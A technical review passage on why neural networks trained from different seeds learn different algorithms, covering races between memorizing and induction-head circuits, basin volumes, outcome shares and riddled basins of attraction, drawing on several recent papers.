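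A network with a single phase label can still use a mixture of algorithms. Park and colleagues found that a weighted combination of the four algorithms reproduced a network's predictions almost exactly, and that the weights changed during training. Near a boundary, the label may describe only the algorithm that contributes most, as it does for a modular-addition network that combines Clock and Pizza circles.

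### Why the stopping time matters

The networks enter G1 soon after training begins. With few chains, they move on to M1 and then gradually to M2. With more chains, they jump from G1 to G2 when the induction head forms. Gibson and colleagues put the boundary $K_1^*$ between these two routes at about 94 chains. Even above this boundary, a network gradually moves from G2 to M2 unless the number of chains is very large, as its training loss slowly falls below the lowest loss that counting pairs can achieve.

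Park and colleagues saw this drift at 128 chains. At about 600 steps, the error fell sharply on both the training chains and new ones. Later it rose again on new chains but not on training chains. The same run therefore counts as generalizing or memorizing depending on when training stops. The number of chains at the boundary between G2 and M2 changes with training time, so a map made at a single stopping time shows the boundary only at that time.

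### How an early circuit starves its rival

Gibson and colleagues explain the boundary at $K_1^*$ with a simple picture in which the network's prediction is a weighted average of the predictions of two circuits:

$$\hat\pi \approx \vartheta\,\hat\pi_a + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_b$$

Here $\hat\pi_a$ and $\hat\pi_b$ are the probabilities that the circuits give to the correct next state, and $\vartheta$ is a gate between 0 and 1. For this boundary, $a$ is the memorizing circuit of M1 and $b$ is the induction head of G2. The loss is $-\log\hat\pi$, so gradient descent raises $\vartheta$ whenever $\hat\pi_a$ is larger than $\hat\pi_b$. The gate also scales the gradient to each circuit's own weights, by a factor of $\vartheta/\hat\pi$ for circuit $a$ and $(1-\vartheta)/\hat\pi$ for circuit $b$.

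Suppose the gate starts at 0.5, with $\hat\pi_a = 0.3$ and $\hat\pi_b = 0.2$. The prediction is 0.25 and both factors are 2, so they favor neither circuit. But the gate moves toward $a$ because $\hat\pi_a$ is slightly higher. By the time the gate is at 0.9 and $\hat\pi_a$ has reached 0.8, the prediction is 0.74. The factor for $a$ is now 1.2 and the factor for $b$ is 0.14, about a fifteenth of its starting value. The induction head has almost stopped learning, although it might have been the better predictor if it had finished.

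This works only if the gate learns faster than the circuits. The result is sharpest when one circuit forms abruptly, as an induction head does, because the head barely affects the prediction until it is nearly complete. Gibson and colleagues offer the equation as an intuition, and they measured the figure of 94 rather than calculating it.

Memorization slows down as the number of chains, $K$, grows, while the induction head forms after about the same number of steps whatever $K$ is, because its speed depends on the statistics of the sequences. In a reduced model with unlimited chains, a rough calculation puts the start of training at a saddle point, like the one in Nguyen and Reddy's two-variable model, so some starting points would lead away from the induction head. A more careful calculation shows two small pushes towards it. One exists because a random chain is slightly more likely than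 chance to return to its state from two steps earlier. When Gibson and colleagues removed this push by resampling that state, the first layer's attention to the previous state grew with the square of time, as their theory predicted, instead of in proportion to time. With unlimited chains, then, every seed should end up counting pairs.

Nguyen and Reddy turned the race into a calculation for their task with items and labels. In their two-variable model, both variables change at rates proportional to $c$, the memorizing part's remaining error, so in-context learning slows as the network memorizes. They add up this error over training:

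$$I_K(t) = 2\int_0^t c(t')\,dt'$$

This quantity works like a clock for in-context learning. It keeps ordinary time while the network has memorized nothing, since $c$ is then one half, and it slows as $c$ falls. The network acquires in-context learning when

$$I_K(t) \approx N\sqrt{2\pi}\;e^{-\beta_0}$$

where $N$ is the number of labelled items in the input, $\beta_0$ is the starting value of the head's matching strength $\beta$, and the other variable, $w$, starts at zero. With $N = 100$, the clock has to reach about 251 if $\beta_0 = 0$, 152 if $\beta_0 = 0.5$ and 413 if $\beta_0 = -0.5$. If the clock stops before the required reading, the network never learns in context.

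In separate experiments with MLPs and no attention, Nguyen and Reddy found that the clock's final reading grew roughly as $K^{0.7}$. Setting this equal to the required reading gives the number of items at which in-context learning starts to win:

$$K^* \propto N^{1/0.7}\;e^{-\beta_0/0.7}$$

The threshold should therefore grow as $N^{1.43}$. In transformers trained with different values of $N$, it grew as $N^{1.41}$. This is a demanding test because the predicted exponent came from networks without attention heads.

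In their task, every item has a permanent label, so memorization can remove all of the error. Real text contains rare words and words with several possible successors, which leave an error that memorization can't remove. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* proves how much of the gradient for the induction head survives once the network has memorized each common token's usual partner. Let $f_r$ be the fraction of queries that involve rare tokens, and let $f_v$ be the probability that a common token is followed by something other than its usual partner. The surviving fraction is

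$$f_r + (1-f_r)\,f_v$$

With $f_r = 0.1$ and $f_v = 0.2$, the induction head learns at 0.28 times its usual speed while memorization is at full strength. This result holds exactly only when the memorized map is infinitely strong and the vocabulary is infinitely large. Muşat et al. also prove that if the relevant pair appears $b$ times in a long context, the gradient for the induction head is about $b$ times larger, so repetition can offset some of the slowdown.

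This factor determines whether the induction head can still form after memorization wins the race. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, which corresponds to $f_r = f_v = 0$, the factor is zero and the induction head stops forming. When the factor is 0.28, the induction head still forms later if training goes on long enough, so seeds that differ early in training could end up alike.

### What the seeds show

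Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 seeds near the threshold. At $K = 9{,}666$, runs either acquired in-context learning fairly early or did not acquire it within about 450,000 steps, with few in between. In their model, the gap arises because the clock slows. Suppose, for illustration, that the clock approaches a final reading $T$ exponentially. A run that needs 80 per cent of $T$ gets there at time $1.6T$, one that needs 95 per cent gets there at $3.0T$, and one that needs 101 per cent never gets there. Only runs that need a reading just below $T$ finish late, and such runs are rare if the required readings vary widely between seeds.

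The threshold $K^*$ depends on $\beta_0$, which the seed sets. The speed of memorization can't account for much of the variation between seeds, because it was almost the same in all three seeds that Nguyen and Reddy compared. If $\beta_0$ ranges from $-0.1$ to $0.1$, $K^*$ ranges from about 15 per cent above its central value to 13 per cent below it. With a central value of 10,000 items, some seeds would memorize and others would generalize when the number of items is between about 8,700 and 11,500.

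For starting values this small, however, the exponential is nearly linear, and the time to learn would vary by only about 10 per cent either way. The times Nguyen and Reddy measured in transformers had a long tail. Either the effective starting values vary much more than this, or something else, such as the random choice of batches, adds variation. Both would produce a similar histogram of outcomes.

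The Markov-chain networks also split into two groups when Gibson and colleagues trained 64 seeds at $K = 94$, next to the boundary. Some formed the induction head early, and the others did not form it within 50,000 steps. In another experiment, with 16 seeds, they varied $K$ and recorded the highest value that the induction-head order parameter reached during training. In each seed, this maximum switched from low to high over a narrow range of $K$, with few intermediate values. The outcomes at a single setting therefore form two clusters, which the 2023 map of Clock and Pizza could not show.

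The second experiment doesn't show how wide the range of $K$ is over which seeds disagree, because the plot shifts each seed's curve so that their thresholds line up. This makes it easy to see that each seed switches sharply, but it removes the differences between thresholds that determine the width of that range.

The split at $K = 94$ is probably temporary. On Gibson and colleagues' map, a network in G2 with this few chains drifts into M2 if training continues, and networks that missed G2 reach M2 through M1, so both groups should end with the same algorithm. At this setting, G2 is a stretch of slow change on the way to M2, not an attractor, and the seeds differ in the route they take. The share of seeds with each outcome after 50,000 steps might be quite different after a million.

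Whether the groups merge can also depend on regularization. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, a network that has learned in context keeps memorizing very slowly. Without weight decay on the attention head, the head's output strength $w$ keeps growing and in-context learning lasts. With decay of strength $\lambda$ on $w$, the output strength settles where

$$w\,e^{w} = \frac{c_3}{\lambda}$$

Here $c_3$ measures the memorizing part's remaining error, which starts near 1 and falls towards 0. With $\lambda = 0.001$, $w$ is about 5.2 when $c_3$ is 1 and 0.57 when $c_3$ has fallen to 0.001. By then the attention head contributes little, and in-context learning fades. The same two groups of seeds could therefore stay apart under one training recipe and merge under another that differs only in weight decay.

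### Moving the boundary

If the boundary at $K_1^*$ comes from a race, changing how fast one circuit forms should move it. In one of two tests of this, Gibson and colleagues slowed the induction head's formation by reducing the gradient on the first layer's attention to the previous state to a tenth of its normal size. This didn't change the forward pass, so the network could represent the same functions as before. They also trained these networks ten times longer to allow for the slower learning. The boundary moved up by a factor of about two.

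They then sped up memorization by giving the second MLP layer a learned vector that identified the chain that generated each sequence. This moved the boundary up by a factor of about ten. They also confirmed that each change altered the speed of its target circuit and had little effect on the other.

The smaller, twofold shift is better evidence for a race, because reducing a gradient changes only the speed of learning. The added vector speeds up memorization, but it also changes the task by giving the network information it would otherwise have to work out from the sequence. Neither capacity nor a comparison of the losses that the finished circuits would reach can explain the twofold shift. However, the result comes from only four seeds, and the shift doesn't convert simply into a ratio of speeds, because reducing the gradient slowed only one of the induction head's two attention steps.

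### A boundary set by capacity

In Nguyen and Reddy's MLP experiments, the threshold near 10,000 items reflects a race between memorization and in-context learning, not a limit on how much the network can memorize. The final reading of their clock distinguishes the two explanations. If the network can't memorize everything, some error always remains, so the clock never stops and in-context learning eventually arrives. If the network can memorize everything, the clock stops and the outcome depends on speed. The clock had a finite final reading for every dataset size from 500 to 50,000 items, so the network had room to memorize the whole dataset in each case.

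For Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues found evidence of both kinds of boundary. An ideal algorithm that recognizes chains from pairs always has a lower training loss than one that counts pairs, so a network with unlimited room should always end in M2. A real one may run out of room. They measured how long a network stayed in G2 before its training loss fell below the pair-counting level, and the time grew roughly as

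$$(K_2^* - K)^{-2}, \qquad K_2^* \approx 7{,}000$$

By this formula, which omits an offset from the paper's fit, the network stays in G2 four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and 36 times as long with 6,000. Above about 7,000 chains, it should stay in G2 permanently.

Another estimate came from the fraction of chains a network had memorized. This fraction declined steadily beyond roughly 256 chains, and a straight line through the data reaches zero at about 5,000. Both estimates are extrapolations, and Gibson and colleagues point out that a network that still seems to generalize might begin to memorize with more training.

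To find what limits memorization, they built a stripped-down network with only the M2 circuit. Its capacity threshold grew roughly exponentially with the length of the averaged vector that identifies the chain, while that vector was too short to hold the whole table of transition probabilities. The threshold fell by a factor of ten when they removed a hidden layer from the part that turns the vector into a prediction, but hardly changed when they deepened the part that encodes the pairs. The limit therefore seems to lie mainly in looking up the stored probabilities. Capacity is a property of the recipe, so seeds should disagree less about this boundary than about the one near 94, but the estimate uses only four seeds, too few to test this.

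### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Race models follow the circuits through training. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, instead ask which strategy would be the best choice given the training data. They treat a memorizing predictor and a generalizing predictor as two hypotheses and give each a posterior probability, the probability of a hypothesis after taking the data into account. The probability rises as a predictor's loss on the training data falls, and it falls as the predictor becomes more complex. In a simplified form,

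$$\ln\frac{P_M}{P_G} = n\,(L_G - L_M) - (C_M - C_G)$$

where $L$ is the loss of each predictor, $C$ is its complexity and $n$ is the amount of training so far. Memorizing many tasks is complex but almost always gives a lower training loss. Early in training the complexity term dominates and the network should generalize, and later the loss term takes over. The boundary is where the two probabilities are equal. If the complexities differ by 1,000 and the losses by 0.05, that happens at $n = 20{,}000$.

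This explanation accounts for much of the same phase diagram. It predicts that a network first generalizes and later memorizes, and that more tasks delay the switch because they make the memorizing predictor more complex. If limited capacity eliminates the difference in loss between the two predictors, the network never switches, which resembles the boundary near 7,000 chains. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that networks with wider MLP layers were closer to the memorizing predictor, and their model captured this with a complexity penalty that falls exponentially with width.

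| | Race between circuits | Loss against complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Training continues | memorizes in the end, if that lowers the loss and some gradient remains | memorizes in the end, if that lowers the loss |
| MLP layers are wider | memorizes more, if width speeds up memorization | memorizes more, because the penalty is smaller |
| Only the induction head learns more slowly | boundary moves | boundary stays, if complexity belongs to the finished predictor |
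| Many seeds at one setting near the boundary | two clusters | one prediction for all seeds |

The reduced-gradient experiment best distinguishes between the accounts because it moved the boundary without changing the loss or complexity of any finished algorithm. The formula could still fit this result if complexity included how hard a predictor is to learn, since slowing the induction head would then make counting pairs more complex. But the penalty would have to change with every adjustment to the optimizer, and most of the explanation would lie in whatever sets the penalty.

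The comparison of losses is also relevant at the lower boundary. Gibson and colleagues calculated that the ideal M1 predictor has a lower loss than counting pairs when there are few chains and a higher one when there are many. Any account based on loss would therefore predict a switch between these two algorithms as $K$ grows, even without a race. A race would predict the same switch, so the position of the boundary in ordinary training can't decide between the two explanations.

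The accounts differ more clearly on the spread over seeds. Loss, complexity and the amount of training are the same for every seed under one recipe, so the formula gives every seed the same answer. A posterior probability of one half might mean that every network blends the two predictors equally, or that half of the networks use each. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how close a network's predictions were to the memorizing predictor, an approach that fits the first reading. However, Gibson and colleagues found few networks with a half-formed induction head at 94 chains. If the second reading were right, the formula would give the share of networks that use each predictor but would not predict which one a given seed learns.

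Reddy is an author of this paper and of both papers on races. The two accounts may each be right about a different part of the phase diagram. The gradual shift from generalizing to memorizing looks like a trade-off that applies to every seed, while the split near 94 chains depends on small differences in timing that the trade-off doesn't account for.

### Circuits that cooperate and compete

A pure race assumes that each circuit would do better without the other. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that strategies can help each other form as well as compete, and they built a small mathematical model with both effects. In their experiments, in-context learning appeared faster, but a form of in-weights learning that also uses the context eventually replaced it. When they made the example in the context match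 the one the network had to label, the in-weights strategy lost its long-run advantage and in-context learning persisted. This fits Nguyen and Reddy's results. Their inputs always contain an exact copy of the queried item, and in-context learning faded only when they regularized the attention head more heavily than the MLP.

In a pure race, slowing one circuit gives the other more time, as it did when Gibson and colleagues slowed the induction head. If the circuits cooperate by sharing parts, slowing one may delay both. This may be true of the induction heads in the three-layer transformers of Muşat and colleagues, because two of the heads use the same first layer. An experimenter could check by freezing one circuit early in training and seeing whether the other forms sooner or later than usual. If it forms later, measuring its speed in a network that contains it alone would not predict which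 seeds learn it, because its speed depends on how far the other circuit has developed in that run.

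## From basins to the share of seeds that reach each outcome

The two-variable model of an attention head gives an outcome share because it combines a separatrix with a distribution of starting values. The same combination works for any network. Suppose that every run under a recipe sees the same data in the same order, so that each set of starting weights leads to exactly one outcome. The share of seeds that end with algorithm $A$ is then

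$$S_A = \int_{B_A} p(\theta_0)\,d\theta_0$$

where $B_A$ is the basin of attraction of $A$ and $p$ is the probability density from which the recipe draws the starting weights $\theta_0$. The share is the probability that a random start lands in the basin. The architecture, the data and the optimizer determine where the basin lies, and the initialization distribution determines how often a run starts there.

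An experimenter can therefore change the share of seeds that reach an outcome without moving any basin. In the two-variable model with a constant push of 0.05, the separatrix is the line $w+\beta = -0.05$. This line is the same in every row of the table, and only the normal distributions for the initial $w$ and $\beta$ differ.

| Mean of $w$ | Mean of $\beta$ | Standard deviation of each | Share that learns in context |
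|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 57% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 64% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.050 | 76% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.025 | 92% |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.050 | 24% |

A run that starts at $w = 0.03$ and $\beta = -0.05$ learns in context under all five distributions. The distributions differ only in how often they produce such a start. Most other changes to the training recipe, such as new data or a different learning rate, move the basins themselves.

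When the order of the data is random, a start no longer belongs to one basin. It has a probability $q_A(\theta_0)$ of reaching $A$, and the share is the average of that probability over all starts:

$$S_A = \int q_A(\theta_0)\,p(\theta_0)\,d\theta_0$$

Very different recipes can have the same share. If half of the starts always lead to $A$ and the other half never do, the share is 50 per cent. It is also 50 per cent if every start leads to $A$ half of the time. Counting outcomes over seeds can't distinguish these cases, but training several networks from each start with different data orders can, because the variation between runs divides into two parts:

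$$S_A(1-S_A) = \operatorname{Var}(q_A) + \operatorname{E}\left[q_A(1-q_A)\right]$$

The first part is the variance due to the starting weights, and the second is the remaining variance due to the data order. For example, if $q_A$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the total variance is $1/4$ and the first part is $1/12$, so the starting weights account for a third of the total.

### Two meanings of basin volume

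"Basin volume" can mean the volume of starting weights from which training reaches a solution, or the volume of weights that already implement it. Weighting the first by the initialization distribution gives the share of seeds that reach the solution. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, distinguish the two and use "basin" only for the whole region that flows towards a low-loss region.

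The two volumes can imply very different shares for the same outcome. For example, a network with a single weight $x$ might have a loss with a hill at $x = 0$ and a valley on either side. The left-hand valley spans $-4$ to 0 but has a floor only 0.1 wide, while the right-hand valley spans 0 to 2 and has a floor 1 wide. If the recipe draws the initial $x$ uniformly from $-4$ to 2, two thirds of the runs end in the left-hand valley. Guessing weights at random and keeping only those on a valley floor would instead give the right-hand valley ten times out of eleven.

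In real networks, the kinds of solution that occupy more of weight space may still tend to have larger basins. According to the volume hypothesis, apart from the loss, which networks training finds depends mainly on how much of weight space each kind occupies. If that were accurate enough, a researcher could use these volumes to predict the share of seeds that reach each outcome, without training any networks.

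Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, estimated two probabilities for the same networks. They defined a function $f$ by the labels that a network gives to a small test set. The first probability is that a network with random weights computes $f$, given that it labels every training item correctly. Random weights almost never fit thousands of training items, so they estimated this probability with a Gaussian process, which describes random networks in the limit of infinite width. The second is the probability that training reaches $f$, which they describe as a measure of the size of $f$'s basin of attraction. They estimated it by training between 10,000 and a million networks in each experiment and counting how often each function appeared.

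In the main experiment, a network learned from 10,000 images to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and its function was defined as its labels on 100 test images. There are about $10^{30}$ ways to label 100 images, but the same few tens of them made up 90 per cent of the probability under both training and random sampling. Each function's two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70 per cent of the probability under training and 99.96 per cent under random sampling.

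Agreement to within a factor of ten is impressive over a range of thirty orders of magnitude, and it supports Mingard and colleagues' claim that the architecture, more than the optimizer, explains why networks generalize. But it is too loose to predict outcome shares, because a predicted 5 per cent could turn out to be 50. They call the remaining differences second-order effects and found that they depend on the batch size, the learning rate and the optimizer. In one comparison, they sampled from an approximation to gradient descent with infinite width and an infinitesimal learning rate. Functions that carried about a third of the probability under ordinary training never appeared in ten million samples.

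Their definition of a function also doesn't distinguish Clock from Pizza. Two networks that answer every sum correctly give the same labels, so they count as one function even if they compute the answers differently. Most of the runs stopped at the first epoch with no training errors. On modular addition, a network stopped at that point would often still be memorizing and would not yet have learned either algorithm.

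### Measuring the weights around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose more directly measure the weights that implement a solution. They start from a trained network and estimate its local volume, which is the probability that a random draw from the initialization distribution lands in the surrounding region where the network's behaviour hardly changes. Their usual criterion for this region is that the network's predictions differ from the trained network's by less than 0.01 nats of KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

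To estimate the volume, they pick a random direction in weight space and move along it until the predictions differ by more than the cutoff. They repeat this for many directions and combine the distances. The formula raises each distance to the power $n$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions, so a few long directions contribute nearly all the volume. Random sampling almost never finds these directions, so the simple estimate is usually too small by millions of orders of magnitude. They improve it by favouring directions in which the loss is flat, using statistics that common optimizers already keep. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability was one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$.

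Their evidence for the volume hypothesis comes from an image classifier trained in two ways. One copy had an extra loss term that rewarded bad performance on a set of held-out images, so it fitted the training images but generalized poorly. Its local volume ended up smaller than the ordinary network's, as the hypothesis predicts, though it was larger for much of training and fell below only after about 30,000 steps. Because the poorly generalizing network was trained with a different loss function, the experiment doesn't show what share of ordinary training runs would find such a network.

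Predicting a share this way would also require very precise estimates of volume. If two algorithms have shares of 70 and 30 per cent, the base-ten logarithms of their volumes should differ by 0.37. For a network like Pythia 31M those logarithms are around 360 million, so an estimate would have to be accurate to about one part in a billion. Scherlis and Belrose say they don't know how close their estimates are to the truth. A share also has to include every network that uses the same algorithm, but the region around one trained network leaves out others, such as copies with their neurons in a different order.

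They think the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which training samples weights exactly in proportion to prior probability and fit, is probably false. In a bowl-shaped valley, gradient descent shrinks the spread of the weights much faster along steep directions than along shallow ones, which distorts the proportions. They favour a weaker version, in which the proportions hold between valleys but not inside each one. For future work, they propose measuring the region of starting weights that leads to a given final behaviour, which is the basin in the outcome-share formula. They note that this measurement would correspond almost exactly to the probability that training produces that behaviour. For now, the practical way to find a share is to train many seeds and count how many reach each outcome.

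### Orbit families in 300 seeds

*Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Discovering Periodic Orbits in the Gravitational Three-Body Problem* (Kollias and Matzakos, 2026) counts outcomes over 100 seeds in each of three conditions. Its networks take a time as input and return the positions of three bodies that attract one another by gravity. The loss combines the distance from 90 noisy observations of a known orbit with a penalty for violating Newton's equations. The networks aren't given the bodies' starting positions or velocities, so many different orbits can satisfy the equations.

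The outcomes fall into families. In a Lagrange orbit the bodies stay at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and in an Euler orbit they stay on a line. In the third family, called BHH after its discoverers Broucke, Hadjidemetriou and Hénon, one body follows a large loop while the other two make smaller ones.

| Observations | Starting weights | Lagrange | Euler | BHH-like | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
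| Lagrange orbit | uniform | 71 | 11 | 12 | 6 |
| Lagrange orbit | normal | 65 | 11 | 13 | 11 |
| BHH orbit | uniform | 38 | 17 | 28 | 17 |

Replacing the observations cut the Lagrange share from 71 to 38 per cent. The 95 per cent Wilson intervals, 61 to 79 and 29 to 48, don't overlap, and a chi-squared test on all four categories gave p < 0.001. The loss depends on the observations, so replacing them changes the loss surface but not the distribution of starting points.

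Kollias and Matzakos found no significant effect of the initialization distribution (p = 0.620 on the same test). This is weak evidence that initialization doesn't matter. The Lagrange share differed by 6 points, and with 100 seeds per distribution the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 7. They say that small effects would go undetected. The two distributions are also similar, since both are versions of a standard recipe that gives the weights the same variance. In the two-variable model, the share changed with the spread and mean of the starting values, and this experiment varied neither.

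Training doesn't always end in the family of solutions with the lowest loss. Among runs given observations of a BHH orbit, those that ended in a BHH-like orbit had the highest average loss of any category, 0.495, against 0.290 for those that ended in a Lagrange orbit. Basins would produce this result, because a run that starts in the basin of a worse solution stays there. However, Kollias and Matzakos inferred basins from the outcomes and don't claim to have proved that they exist.

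Some of the categories also depend on a step after training. Before classifying an orbit, Kollias and Matzakos used a numerical method to adjust the network's answer until it became an exact periodic orbit. In the first condition, the adjustment averaged about 7 per cent for the Lagrange orbits and 3 per cent for the Euler orbits, but 23 per cent for the BHH-like orbits and 58 per cent for those in the "other" category. The numerical method has its own basins, so it may have determined the family of some orbits in the last two groups.

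These outcomes are solutions to a physical problem, whereas Clock and Pizza are different computations that give the same answers. The study doesn't examine how the networks compute their solutions, and two networks that return the same Lagrange orbit might represent it differently inside. The seed counts therefore show that the share of seeds reaching an outcome can respond strongly to the data, but not that shares of algorithms respond the same way.

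### How small a change can alter a run

An outcome share describes the starts in a basin as a group. Measuring a single start precisely may not be enough to predict where it leads, because small disturbances can change where training ends up. Kwok and colleagues tested disturbances of many sizes at many points in training, using pairs of copied networks. In an image classifier, noise with a size of 0.01 per cent of the initial weights, added at the start, was enough to put the two networks in different valleys of the loss. Reordering the neurons of one network to match the other did not remove the rise in loss between them, so the networks probably differed in more than the order of their neurons.

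The same small disturbance had much less effect after the first 0.5 per cent of training. After the halfway point, only noise as large as 10 per cent of the initial weights separated the two copies. Wider and shallower networks were less sensitive, as were networks whose learning rate rose more slowly at the start. Combining both changes reduced the initial sensitivity further but did not eliminate it. The Adam optimizer and weight decay made networks more sensitive, which matters for modular addition because Zhong and colleagues used a variant of Adam with strong weight decay.

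We can use $q_A(\theta_t)$, the probability that a run with weights $\theta_t$ at step $t$ will end with $A$, to describe sensitivity that fades. If early weights leave the outcome open and later weights settle it, $q_A$ gradually moves towards 0 or 1 in each run as the outcome becomes predictable. By the law of total probability, the average of $q_A$ over all runs equals the share $S_A$ at every step.

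Pre-training usually reduces sensitivity. Kwok and colleagues found that fine-tuned networks were far less sensitive than networks trained from random weights. But in some language models, more pre-training made fine-tuning less stable, and the pattern varied with the task.

### Riddled basins

Kwok and colleagues showed that small changes can matter, but they did not show whether even smaller changes would stop mattering. If two basins meet at a smooth boundary, the outcome is uncertain only for starts very close to it, and halving the uncertainty in the starting weights halves the fraction of uncertain starts. In *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, Ly and Gong (2025, since revised) propose that training can produce riddled basins, which make the outcome much harder to predict. Every start in a riddled basin has a positive volume of starts arbitrarily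 close to it that lead somewhere else.

They measure this with the fraction $f(\varepsilon)$ of pairs of starts, at most $\varepsilon$ apart in each weight, that end in different outcomes. For small $\varepsilon$ this fraction follows a power law:

$$f(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\phi}$$

The number $\phi$ is the uncertainty exponent. To halve $f$, an experimenter has to make $\varepsilon$ smaller by a factor of $2^{1/\phi}$.

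| Uncertainty exponent | Factor by which starts must be finer to halve the unpredictability |
|---|---|
| 1 (smooth boundary) | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.080 | about 5,800 |
| 0 | no factor is enough |

The value 0.080 comes from a network with four weights and two hidden neurons:

$$f_\theta(x) = \tfrac12\left[v_1\tanh(\sqrt2\,u_1x) + v_2\tanh(\sqrt2\,u_2x)\right]$$

Ly and Gong trained it on eight data points with plain gradient descent, so nothing in the training was random. If the two neurons start with identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical. The weight settings in which the neurons are identical form a plane that training can't leave. A second such plane contains the settings in which one neuron is the negative of the other.

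At a learning rate of 2.7, training inside the first plane moves chaotically and never settles. A run that starts near the plane closes the gap to it by about 2 per cent per step on average over the long term, but the gap grew in 29 per cent of 32-step stretches and in 0.7 per cent of 512-step stretches. If the gap grows enough, the run moves away from the plane and ends in the other plane or diverges to infinity. The chaotic motion brings runs from all over the basin near the places where this happens, so the starts that escape are scattered through the basin at every scale. A map of 2,047 by 2,047 starts showed the outcomes interleaved, and further magnification kept revealing more detail. Ly and Gong then trained 10,000 pairs of starts at each distance to measure the exponent.

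The riddling depends on the learning rate. At 0.1 the same network had no riddling, and at 1 its basins had both riddled and solid regions.

For larger networks, Ly and Gong trained about 500,000 models in total, with several architectures, datasets and optimizers. Their main example is a handwritten-digit classifier with 12,036 weights, trained on images of which they had deliberately mislabelled half. Some neurons in its last hidden layer shrank to zero during training, and Ly and Gong identified each run's destination by which neurons did. A grid of 255 by 255 starts led to 1,772 different destinations. Around one chosen start, the uncertainty exponent was $0.000 \pm 0.002$ across ten orders of magnitude of $\varepsilon$. They found the same value on a processor that gives exactly repeatable results, which rules out random hardware errors as the cause. Two starts that differed only by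 flips of the last binary digit of a weight still reached different destinations 47.7 per cent of the time.

### What a riddled destination means for algorithms

Ly and Gong count two destinations if neuron 3 vanishes in one run and neuron 7 in another, even though the two final networks may be the same apart from the order of their neurons. Different destinations can therefore implement the same algorithm, so the near-zero exponent for destinations could greatly exaggerate how unpredictable the algorithm is.

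Ly and Gong address part of this problem with a functional exponent, which replaces the fraction of different destinations with a measure of how differently two networks behave. One such measure is churn, the fraction of inputs to which the networks give different answers. In the main example, churn stayed at about 2.9 per cent however close the starts were, and the functional exponent was $0.00 \pm 0.01$. They got similar results with 32 measures of similarity. Since churn was low and average accuracies were about 97.6 per cent, the choice of start mostly affected details of the networks' behaviour. A functional exponent also doesn't directly measure the shape of a basin, as Ly and Gong acknowledge.

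The mislabelled images made training faster but are not essential. The same classifier trained on correct labels gave a destination exponent of $-0.003 \pm 0.007$ and churn of about 3.5 per cent, though churn dropped to zero at the smallest distances. The language model BERT was also fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive. With a learning rate near the best one, pairs of networks disagreed on 27 per cent of reviews on average, and starting them closer together did not reduce the disagreement. At a learning rate 500 times lower, they disagreed on only 0.1 per cent but performed worse. In most of the settings tested, the learning rate that gave the best performance also gave the least reproducible networks.

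In a large network, a flat curve of $f(\varepsilon)$ is consistent with riddling but doesn't prove it, because computer arithmetic limits how close two starts can be. The evidence is complete only for the four-weight model, where Ly and Gong checked each condition that dynamical systems theory requires for riddling.

It is unknown whether the basins of Clock and Pizza are riddled. An experimenter could test this near the phase boundary of the 2023 map by perturbing one set of initial weights by many different amounts, training each copy, and classifying it by gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance. If the fraction of pairs with different labels shrank in proportion to the perturbation, the boundary would be smooth, and a precise measurement of the initial weights would be enough to predict the algorithm. If the fraction stayed the same as the perturbation shrank, the initial weights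 would not predict the algorithm at any achievable precision. The same test would work for the seeds that split into two groups near 94 Markov chains.

### Stable shares from unpredictable runs

A riddled basin still has a definite volume, so the integral that defines its share still has a value. An experimenter can estimate the share as usual, and the error depends on the share and the number of seeds, whatever the basin's shape.

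Shares are also much less sensitive to small changes than single runs are. Suppose that a recipe draws each weight from a normal distribution, and that an experimenter adds $\delta$ standard deviations to one particular weight in every start while leaving the rest of the recipe alone. The old and new distributions of starts overlap almost completely, and the share of any outcome can change by at most

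$$|S_A' - S_A| \le 2\,\Phi(\delta/2) - 1 \approx 0.4\,\delta$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal probability function from the two-variable model. With $\delta = 0.001$ the limit is 0.04 percentage points. This holds for basins of any shape, including riddled ones, in which the same shift could change the outcome of a large fraction of the individual runs. The runs that leave a basin almost exactly balance those that enter it.

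The measurements of Ly and Gong also limit how well anyone could predict a run in the riddled region around their chosen start. If the outcomes there have shares $s_1, s_2, \dots$, two random starts differ in outcome with probability

$$f = 1 - \sum_i s_i^2$$

With $f = 0.477$ the squares of the shares add up to 0.523, so the most common destination must have a share between 52 and 72 per cent, and always guessing it would be right that often. Measuring the starting weights more precisely would not noticeably improve the guess, but running the training on the repeatable processor would give the right answer every time.

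## Explaining the spread of outcomes and explaining one run

A researcher who knows an outcome share can predict roughly how many of the next hundred seeds will learn each algorithm. It is less clear whether the share explains what any one seed learned. In an invented example, 90 per cent of seeds learn Clock and 10 per cent learn Pizza, and widening the network raises the Pizza share to 40 per cent. Seed 17, trained on the narrower network, learned Pizza.

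The 10 per cent share can't explain itself, and comparing it with the wider network's share doesn't show how width affects the outcome. Of these facts, the share might explain only that seed 17 ended with Pizza. Perhaps that happened because every run under this recipe has a 10 per cent chance of ending that way. Philosophers of science disagreed in the 1960s and 1970s about whether such a statement explains anything.

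### Improbable outcomes

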